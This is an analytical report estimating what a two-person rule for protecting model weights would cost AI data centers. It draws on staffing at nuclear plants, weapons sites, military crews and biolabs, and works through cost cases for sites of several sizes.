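Section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a US plant with one operating reactor to have at least four licensed operators on every shift, two of them senior. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and another licensed operator must always be at the controls. The control room therefore always has at least two people, as a literal reading of the SL5 draft would require in every protected room. Filling the four posts around the clock takes 21 employees, at 5.25 per post. The plant's owner pays them from its operating budget, regardless of workload.

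Both operators have their own work, so nobody counts either of them as the cost of a two-person rule. The same is true of the operators in the plant's two alarm stations, who watch alarms and cameras from separate rooms so that a single attack can't disable both stations. Neither operator can unlock a protected area without the other's agreement.

The second alarm station is unusual because a regulator's staff has estimated its cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024) gives estimates, in 2021 dollars, for the station and for armed responders, the guards who would fight off an attack.

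| Requirement | People on duty | Employees | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second alarm station | 1 (implied) | about 5 | about $500,000 |
| Armed responders | 10 | 50 | $5 million |

Both rows use five employees per post, slightly fewer than the hours method gives. Besides pay, a plant spends at least $1 million to build the station, and it also pays for staff training, weapons and administration.

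The NRC wanted to let some advanced reactors move the second station off site, where it could serve several plants. If five plants shared one, each would pay about $100,000 a year for staff instead of $500,000. But a plant would first have to analyze what an attack could do and show that its security would still be adequate. The NRC expected some of these reactors to qualify because they hold less radioactive material and would release it more slowly. A small AI data center couldn't make a similar argument, since a copy of the weights stolen from it would do as much harm as a copy stolen from a large data center.

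Standing posts are also an obvious place to cut costs. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed loosening its security and fitness-for-duty rules, a change it expected to save the industry and the agency $45 million to $52 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. At $5 million per site, the expected savings equal the responders' pay at nine or ten sites. Nuclear plants need the regulator's permission to make such cuts, but an AI company that certified itself against the SL5 draft could drop a second post on its own unless a customer's contract required the post.

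### What the 2009 security rule paid for

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security, and the plants responded by adding guard posts, patrols and more thorough background checks. In 2009 the NRC made many of these orders permanent and added new requirements. Its *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* put the cost for all 65 sites at a one-time $115.7 million plus $38.7 million a year, or about $1.8 million plus $595,000 a year per site.

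| Item | Yearly cost, all sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity training and equipment | $17.9 million | 46% |
| Security drills and exercises | $12.1 million | 31% |
| Records of who has access | $3.6 million | 9% |
| Coordinating safety and security work | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Everything else, less savings | $2.4 million | 6% |

None of the items is for two-person work. The staff counted only what the new rule added to the earlier orders, so the total excludes posts that plants had already created to comply with those orders. The yearly cost per site is not the cost of a second guard, although it happens to be close to the cost of one round-the-clock post.

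The item that most resembles two-person work is a saving. Previously, a security escort had to accompany vehicles inside the protected area even if the driver was allowed to be there alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements* calculates what each site would save without these escorts:

**400 vehicles × 1.5 hours × $25 an hour = $15,000 a year**

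The 600 hours are about a third of one employee's working year. Like the NRC's estimate for its abandoned two-person rule on nuclear material, this calculation counts hours, not the number of posts that must be staffed. A plant would save nothing in pay if it kept the same number of guards on each shift.

The result also depends heavily on who does the escorting. The analysis uses a rate of $25 an hour for a security escort's time and $100 for most other staff. At the higher rate, the same 600 hours would have been worth $60,000. An AI data center operator faces a similar choice between a guard and a technician as the second person, though the pay gap would probably be smaller.

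Equipping escorts costs little by comparison. The NRC allowed each site $33,600 for radios and other devices that escorts could use to call for help, and $4,000 to revise escort training. An AI site that followed the SL5 draft would need wired phones instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC to require armed escorts, which would have limited the job to more expensive employees, but the agency declined.

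Nuclear plants can probably absorb occasional two-person work more easily than AI sites. The cybersecurity estimate assumes that 2,000 people at each plant need training, while the first phase at Abilene was expected to create 100 jobs. A plant therefore has many more candidates for a two-hour job during the day, although far fewer of them are there at night.

### Limits on working hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 fatigue rule limits the hours a plant can assign to its existing crews. The agency's *Regulatory Analysis of the Final Rulemaking to Amend the Fitness-for-Duty Rule* estimated that the fatigue provisions would cost the industry $11.8 million upfront and $31.5 million a year. The yearly cost averages about $485,000 per site across 65 sites.

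Just over half of the yearly cost, $16.5 million, comes from restricting waivers, which plants had used to let employees exceed the limits. Required days off account for another $7.1 million. Most of the rest pays for training, rosters and tracking hours. A plant would bear these costs of keeping workers rested whether its employees worked alone or in pairs.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff didn't expect the required days off to make plants hire larger crews for normal operation. According to *Subpart I*, an appendix to the NRC's analysis, each site would need only about half a full-time employee to prepare rosters that complied. Plants needed extra workers mainly during refueling outages, when crews often worked 12-hour shifts six or seven days a week. The rule cut the average week for operators, radiation safety staff and chemists from 72 hours to 67.2, so a plant needed about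 7% more people to do the same work.

Plants could fill that gap with temporary contractors, but an AI site could do so only with contractors it had already cleared.

The main limits are:

- An employee may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days.
- Employees normally get at least 10 hours off between shifts, and a 34-hour break in any nine-day period.
- On 12-hour shifts, maintenance staff must average at least two days off a week and guards at least three. Looser requirements apply during the first 60 days of an outage.

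These limits determine how many absences a crew can cover. Filling two posts around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. Guards on 12-hour shifts may average up to 48 hours a week, so two posts need at least seven guards. A staff of 11 could fill both posts with four people absent, but the other seven would have to work the maximum. Maintenance staff may average up to 60 hours, so two posts need at least six. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) later let plants replace the minimum days off with an average of no more than 54 hours a week. At that limit, two posts need at least seven people.

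The limits would also make night call-outs more expensive, because a technician who left at 6 a.m. couldn't start another shift until 4 p.m. No one could work more than 26 hours of a 41-hour recovery like Cloudflare's, so each position in a pair would need at least two people taking turns.

Fatigue is a particular problem for someone whose only task is to watch because, as the NRC staff noted, tasks requiring sustained attention are among the first to suffer. They cited studies in which people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. A second person who gets up at 7 a.m. and comes in from home at 2 a.m. without sleeping again has been awake for 19 hours, and could miss a theft even though their presence satisfies the two-person rule.

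### Energy Department weapons sites

The US Energy Department requires two-person work for some tasks with nuclear weapons and weapons-grade material. Companies under contract to the department run its main weapons sites. At one of these sites, Pantex in Texas, technicians assemble and take apart warheads in teams. Managers assign the whole team when they plan a job, so no technician has to find a partner when the work begins.

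People in the most sensitive jobs must also belong to the Human Reliability Program. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, the program continuously evaluates whether anything, such as a mental disorder, alcohol or drugs, may impair a person's judgment or reliability. Federal regulations require members to hold a high-level clearance and renew their certification every year. The renewal includes a supervisor's review, a medical assessment and a check of the person's security file. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests.

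The program affects staffing because a supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must remove that person from sensitive work immediately, before any investigation. If only two certified people are on shift, removing one stops the work. A site therefore has to certify more people than its roster requires. The SL5 draft's rescreening every 13 months is about as frequent as the Energy Department's, so AI sites would need similar backup staff.

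The cost of two-person work is spread over at least two budgets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, received about $1 billion for security in fiscal year 2024. That money pays for guards, alarms, clearances and nuclear material accounting. The technicians who work in pairs are paid mainly from the budgets for producing and maintaining weapons. None of these budgets lists the second technician separately. Dividing the $1 billion by the number of sites would give the average security spending per site, which leaves out most of the technicians' pay.

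An AI company could easily lose track of the cost in the same way. The rule would appear as a security expense if the security department paid for a cleared guard, but as a higher maintenance cost if the data center's operations team hired a second technician.

### Military crews and cryptographic keys

The US armed forces apply a "two-person concept" to nuclear weapons. It requires two authorized people who each know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The NRC's abandoned rule set much the same standard, which is stricter than the SL5 draft's.

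The Air Force's land-based missile crews are the clearest example of round-the-clock staffing. Two officers are on duty at all times in each of 45 underground launch control centers, which makes 90 posts. The officers have traditionally worked 24-hour shifts in which one may sleep while the other stays awake, which two technicians couldn't do during a repair.

Long shifts also cause lapses. In 2013 it emerged that the Air Force had punished missile officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept. Crew members could sleep, but only with the door shut. A roster that lists two people on duty therefore doesn't prove that both were doing what the two-person rule requires.

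Military planners calculate how many people each post requires much as Liebert and Miller do for jails, and they usually get about five. That number determines how many positions are authorized, and central personnel budgets pay the service members who fill them. A commander who has to provide a second person is therefore more likely to notice a shortage of people than an added expense.

US rules require "two-person integrity" for top-secret cryptographic keys, which means that nobody may handle the keys alone. Between uses, the keys can stay in a safe with two locks, and no single person knows both combinations. Two people are needed only when someone opens the safe, so the rule doesn't require a permanent crew. An AI operator could protect spare drives that hold model weights in the same way, but not running servers.

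The rules also make exceptions where a second person is hard to provide. For example, the US Navy's key-management manual has exempted certain mobile units while they operate in the field. Sending keys in encrypted form reduces the labor further. A key can stay encrypted until it is inside the device that uses it, so fewer people handle a usable key. Current GPUs don't keep weights safe from someone at the rack, but ones that did would offer AI sites a similar saving.

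### Biological laboratories

High-containment laboratories are the closest comparison for an AI data center that might adopt a two-person rule, because their directors debated one before it took effect. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had often worked alone in the laboratory at night. Officials then considered requiring two people in laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

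The directors of the major US laboratories at the highest safety level, BSL-4, met that year to discuss a two-person rule. LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*, report that the directors preferred video monitoring because they considered it cheaper, more efficient, and better for safety and security than a second person. Recorded video also lets a reviewer check afterward what someone did.

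Their safety argument is that a second person in the laboratory can also be infected. Everyone inside wears a pressurized suit and works in a confined space, sometimes with needles or infected animals. Someone with no task of their own adds to the crowding and the risk. But a colleague in the room, unlike a camera, can help a worker who collapses or tears a suit.

The directors had an interest in the outcome because their laboratories would have had to find and train the extra people. Their conclusion also rested on shared professional judgment rather than a trial comparing accidents or thefts under the two arrangements. It is good evidence that experienced managers expected a heavy burden, but it does little to show that cameras protect as well as people do.

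Only part of the argument carries over to AI data centers. A second technician in a server room faces noise and electrical hazards but no risk of infection, so the main safety objection doesn't apply. The cost objection still does, but the SL5 draft bans cameras, which the directors preferred as a substitute. Laboratories have less reason to ban cameras, because filming a sample doesn't copy the pathogen.

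### How many people fail vetting, and how long does it take?

In 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded 135,702 drug and alcohol tests at nuclear plants, of which 0.72% were positive. The rate varied with the reason for the test.

| Reason for the test | Positive in 1990 | Positive in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Before employment or access | 1.26% | 0.82% |
| Random | 0.37% | 0.29% |
| Suspicion or after an accident | 29.23% | 9.13% |
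| All tests | 0.87% | 0.72% |

Each year, plants had to conduct random tests equal in number to half their covered workforce. At the 2005 failure rate, a crew of 11 would lose someone to a failed random test about once every 60 years. An employer hiring 100 people would lose fewer than one, on average, to the test required before access. These rates understate total losses because they exclude people who fail background checks or psychological assessments and people who don't apply because they expect to fail.

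Broader reliability programs remove more people. The US military removed roughly 3 to 5% of the members of its Personnel Reliability Program each year from 1975 to 1990, according to figures compiled by Herbert Abrams, a Stanford University physician who studied the safety of nuclear weapons. The reasons included drug use, alcohol and poor performance. At those rates, a crew of 11 would lose one person every two or three years. The figures are old and come from a young military workforce, so the rate for experienced technicians may be lower.

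In 2009 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national reliability program for laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, because the evidence that such programs stop insider threats was too weak to justify the burden on researchers. An AI company that copied the military's program would likewise be uncertain whether it stopped enough insider threats to justify losing employees.

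The direct cost of vetting is low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that a background check takes a manager six hours and costs $900, in 2008 dollars. People in critical jobs also repeat a psychological assessment every five years, which costs about $450 per person, including the employee's time. Checking a crew of 11 once would cost about $10,000, plus around $5,000 for each round of assessments. The NRC allowed $56,000 a year per site for access records, compared with $15,600 for a psychologist to give and score the tests for new applicants.

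A contractor who will be on site for a day is cheaper to escort than to vet, while one who will stay for several weeks is cheaper to vet. At $25 an hour, the $900 cost of vetting would pay for 36 hours of one escort's time, or 18 hours of two escorts' time. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed giving nuclear builders a similar choice by letting them escort some construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol program.

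Waiting for approval costs more than the checks themselves. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of US top-secret clearances took about eight months. A private company could screen people faster, but it has less access to government records and lacks a federal investigator's powers.

A long wait matters most when employees leave often. In its estimate of training costs, the NRC assumed that a quarter of nuclear plant workers would be replaced each year. If cleared technicians were replaced at the same rate and each replacement took eight months to approve, one job in six would be vacant at any time. Keeping two posts filled would then take about 13 funded jobs instead of 10 or 11. By comparison, removing 3 to 5% of the crew each year for unreliability would add less than half a job.

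A site can avoid most of these vacancies by vetting people before it needs them. A site with 11 employees that loses a quarter of them each year needs almost three replacements a year. If approval takes eight months, about two candidates would be in vetting on average. While they wait, they could work outside the protected rooms, for example testing repaired parts or preparing spare nodes.

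## What would the rule cost a large AI site in a year?

A two-person rule would cost a 100,000-GPU site with several technicians on every shift about $1 million a year. Such a site costs more than $1 billion a year to own and run, so the rule would add less than 0.1%. A site with isolated rooms in several buildings, strict vetting and frequent vendor visits might pay $5 million to $6 million a year. In both cases, most of the money would go to extra staff.

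The yearly cost has four parts:

**yearly cost = added employees × full employment cost + escort and vendor charges + lost GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + expected extra outage hours × cost per hour**

Ten more employees at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. That equals the value of 5 to 7.5 hours of a 100,000-GPU cluster's time at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

### What does a technician cost?

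The Wallstreetcn article *年薪6.6万美元起* ("From $66,000 a Year") puts the lower end of US data center technicians' pay at $66,000. A cleared technician who works nights would probably earn more, and the employer also pays for benefits, hiring and training.

| | Starting technician | Cleared technician | Cleared technician, strict vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $66,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
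| Night premium | $2,200 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $34,100 | $46,500 | $62,000 |
| Hiring, vetting and training | $3,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total, rounded | $105,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Only the $66,000 is a reported wage; the two higher salaries and the figures for hiring, vetting and training are assumptions. The night premium assumes 10% more pay for a third of each employee's hours. Benefits and payroll taxes add 50%, the share that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used for benefits when it estimated the cost of its own two-person rule. The first total is close to the commission's allowance of about $100,000 for each employee in a nuclear plant's second alarm station.

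If a quarter of the technicians leave each year, $10,000 per job a year provides $40,000 for each replacement. The table excludes pay for new employees waiting for clearance.

### What is a GPU-hour worth?

In October 2026, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 was $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cases below use $2.74 because it reflects what customers paid. Operators could get a more current price from the hourly indexes described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which cover the H100, the older A100 and the newer B200.

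Some large customers pay far more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from company filings that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google pays SpaceX about $11.46. Either side can end these contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Longer commitments are usually cheaper. Microsoft pays the data center company IREN $9.7 million per megawatt per year under a five-year contract, while the cloud company CoreWeave reported about $40 million for contracts of three to six months. IREN and CoreWeave may measure megawatts differently, but an AI developer that had to replace lost computing at short notice would probably pay a price closer to CoreWeave's.

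The value of a lost GPU-hour also depends on whether anyone needs it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while the price of AI output fell. A company that sells AI output might therefore earn less from a GPU-hour than a replacement would cost. By late November, sellers had a glut of servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A cloud company with unsold servers loses almost no revenue when a broken node waits a few more hours for repair.

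At $2.74 an hour, a GPU out of service for a year means about $24,000 of lost computing. A cleared technician at $150,000 a year therefore costs about as much as having six GPUs out of service all year.

### What does the whole site cost?

Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center in the United States costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. This includes electricity, staff, maintenance, and the purchase price of the servers and buildings spread over their working lives. For a one-gigawatt site, the yearly cost would be about $7 billion if the servers lasted seven years and $13 billion if they lasted three.

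A rack of 72 GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so 100,000 GPUs need at least 139 megawatts. The first phase at Abilene, which has about that many GPUs, has 206 megawatts. At $8.5 million per megawatt, a site of this size would cost about $1.2 billion to $1.75 billion a year, or $1.40 to $2.00 per GPU-hour.

Labor is such a small share of the cost because AI sites are so expensive to build and equip. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the hardware in one 100-kilowatt rack costs $3 million, twice the yearly cost of ten technicians. If all 100 employees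 expected for Abilene's first phase cost $150,000 each, they would make up only about 1% of the site's yearly cost.

### Three worked cases

All three cases use $2.74 per GPU-hour, IBM's worst-case rate of 5% of nodes crashing each month, and a rule that requires two people per task. They also use a guessed rate of one major outage every five years that needs people in the server rooms.

The large site has 100,000 GPUs in ten halls and six technicians on duty at all hours.

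- *Staff:* The 21 repairs a day take an hour each, so second people spend 7,665 hours a year on them. At 1,670 hours per employee, replacing that time takes 4.6 people, rounded up to five. They cost $150,000 each.
- *Escorts and vendors:* The site's own technicians make the repairs, so there are no extra charges.
- *Lost computing:* Each repair starts half an hour later, which loses 30,660 GPU-hours a year.
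- *Outages:* Each hall needs an hour of work after a power failure. Six technicians would finish in two hours alone or four hours in pairs. Two extra hours every five years average 0.4 hours a year, at $274,000 an hour.

An AI developer rents a small hall for 63 nodes (504 GPUs), with no spares. It has enough cleared staff during the day but only one technician at night.

- *Staff:* The developer hires nobody.
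- *Escorts and vendors:* The landlord keeps a cleared technician on call at night for an assumed $2,000 a month, plus $375 for each one-hour repair. About 13 of the 38 repairs a year happen at night.
- *Lost computing:* The technician takes an hour to arrive, and all 504 GPUs stand idle until then. This loses 6,552 GPU-hours a year.
- *Outages:* A major outage also lasts an hour longer, which adds an average of 0.2 hours a year.

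The large site has 100,000 GPUs in ten isolated rooms across four buildings, and it uses strict vetting and vendor escorts. Without the rule, each building would have one technician on duty.

- *Staff:* A second post in each building takes 21 employees. If a quarter leave each year and each replacement waits eight months for clearance, the site also pays an average of 3.5 people who are still being vetted. The total rounds to 25, at $200,000 each.
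- *Escorts and vendors:* Vendor engineers make ten three-hour visits a week. They don't count toward the two, so the site pays a contractor $250 an hour for one more escort on each visit.
- *Lost computing:* Each of the 21 daily repairs starts an hour later, which loses 61,320 GPU-hours a year.
- *Outages:* Each building has a pair in place, so recovery takes as many rounds of work as before. Strict entry procedures add an hour per outage, or 0.2 hours a year.

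| Yearly cost | Large site, staffed shifts | Small leased hall | Large site, isolated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added employees | $750,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Escort and vendor charges | $0 | $28,900 | $390,000 |
| Lost GPU-hours | $84,000 | $18,000 | $168,000 |
| Extra outage time | $110,000 | $300 | $55,000 |
| Total, rounded | $944,000 | $47,000 | $5.6 million |
| Cost per GPU | $9 | $93 | $56 |

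The rule costs the small hall the least in total but the most per GPU. The $47,000 is still only 0.4% of the $12 million a year that the hall's GPUs would rent for. Paying 1.75 employees to fill a second night post would cost $262,500, more than five times as much as the on-call arrangement. If a spare could replace each failed node, the cost of lost computing would fall from $18,000 to about $300.

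The third case costs $5.6 million a year, six times as much as the first, though both sites have the same number of GPUs and node repairs. That is 0.3 to 0.5% of the site's yearly cost. If the site followed the SL5 draft literally and kept two people in each of the ten rooms at all times, it would need 105 employees. At $200,000 each, they would cost $21 million a year, or 1.2 to 1.8% of the site's yearly cost.

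### Which assumption matters most?

The number of added employees matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time in the first case, which costs $944,000.

| Assumption | Low value | Yearly total | High value | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added employees | 0 | $0.19 million | 26 | $4.09 million |
| Extra wait per repair | None | $0.86 million | 12 hours | $2.88 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2 | $0.89 million | $11.46 | $1.56 million |
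| Major outages | None | $0.83 million | One a year | $1.38 million |
| Cost per employee | $105,000 | $0.72 million | $200,000 | $1.19 million |

The low staffing value applies if the six technicians on each shift have enough spare time to accompany one another. The high value comes from the most demanding staffing example, which has 21 three-hour repairs a day. An operator could narrow this range by measuring how long technicians spend in the server rooms. A better estimate of wages would change the total much less.

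An operator can save on staff by leaving broken machines until later, but it loses computing while they wait. Suppose the site repairs nodes only during an eight-hour shift on weekdays. Including weekends, a failed node waits an average of 15 hours for the next shift to start, which keeps 41 to 107 GPUs out of service. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the lost computing is worth about $1 million to $2.6 million a year. In the staffing examples, deferring repairs takes 6 to 20 fewer employees than round-the-clock cover, which saves $0.9 million to $3 million a year, roughly as much as the site loses. At $5.27 per GPU-hour, the lost computing would be worth $1.9 million to $4.9 million a year, and the site would do better to keep round-the-clock cover.

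Weekly visits are harder to justify financially. If each repair waits an average of three and a half days for the next visit, 224 to 588 GPUs are out of service at any given time, and the lost computing costs $5.4 million to $14 million a year. Employing the 11 to 53 people who could repair machines around the clock costs $1.7 million to $8 million a year. Weekly visits make sense for a site that wants very few entries for security reasons, or one with computing capacity it can't sell.

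### When does a resident night pair pay for itself?

Keeping two people on site for an eight-hour night shift takes 3.5 employees and costs $525,000 a year. The table shows how many hours of cluster-wide outage they would have to prevent each year to cover their cost. The second-person rows are for sites that already have one technician at night.

| Site | Added at night | Yearly cost | Outage hours to prevent |
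|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs | A pair | $525,000 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 GPUs | A second person | $262,500 | 1.0 |
| 504 GPUs | A pair | $525,000 | 380 |
| 504 GPUs | A second person | $262,500 | 190 |

At the large site, the pair would also make ordinary repairs that would otherwise wait until morning. That delay keeps 4 to 9 GPUs out of service on average, a loss of about $100,000 to $220,000 a year. Subtracting that loss from the pair's cost leaves an amount the pair would recover by preventing only 1.1 to 1.6 hours of outage a year. A second person who joins a lone night technician would need to prevent 0.2 to 0.6 hours.

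Even these small numbers may be hard to reach. If an on-call pair can arrive within an hour, a resident pair saves at most about an hour per outage, so reaching them would take one or two cluster-wide outages every year during the night shift. With one major outage every five years, a third of them at night, a resident pair would save an average of four minutes a year. A site with so few outages would have to justify the pair by ordinary repairs, or by a leak or cooling failure in which an hour's delay would damage equipment.

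A resident pair can pay for itself when computing is expensive. At $11.46 per GPU-hour, leaving night repairs until morning would cost $400,000 to $900,000 a year. At the higher failure rates, avoiding that loss would cover the cost of the pair even if they prevented no outages.

Avoided downtime doesn't justify a night pair at the small hall. The hall has no spares, so each of its 13 night failures a year stops the whole cluster. If nobody came until morning, the average wait would be about four hours, for a total of 52 hours a year. That is far below the 190 hours needed to justify the cost of even one additional person.

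### Costs outside the formula

The formula assumes that an operator can hire cleared technicians if it pays enough, but the operator may not find them in time. Half of US data center technician vacancies had been advertised for more than a month, according to *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle are working with colleges to train more technicians (Valley, 2026, *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers*). These programs could ease the shortage over time, but graduates would still need vetting.

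Many of the people already in a data center may work for other companies. Wallstreetcn describes a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, where as many as 120 people may be on site but only about 50 are regular employees. The others include contract guards and customers' staff, whose employers would have to agree before an AI company could have them serve as the second person for an entry.

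If a shortage of technicians with clearance made a site open just one week late, the loss could exceed the annual cost of the most expensive of the three cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is almost $10 million per week of delay if the loss is proportional.

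Vetting crews early and installing hardware before any weights arrive would avoid much of this risk in a new hall, but not during upgrades to a running one. If 10,000 new GPUs sat idle for a day while a crew waited for escorts, the lost computing would be worth about $660,000, almost as much as the five extra employees in the first case cost in a year.
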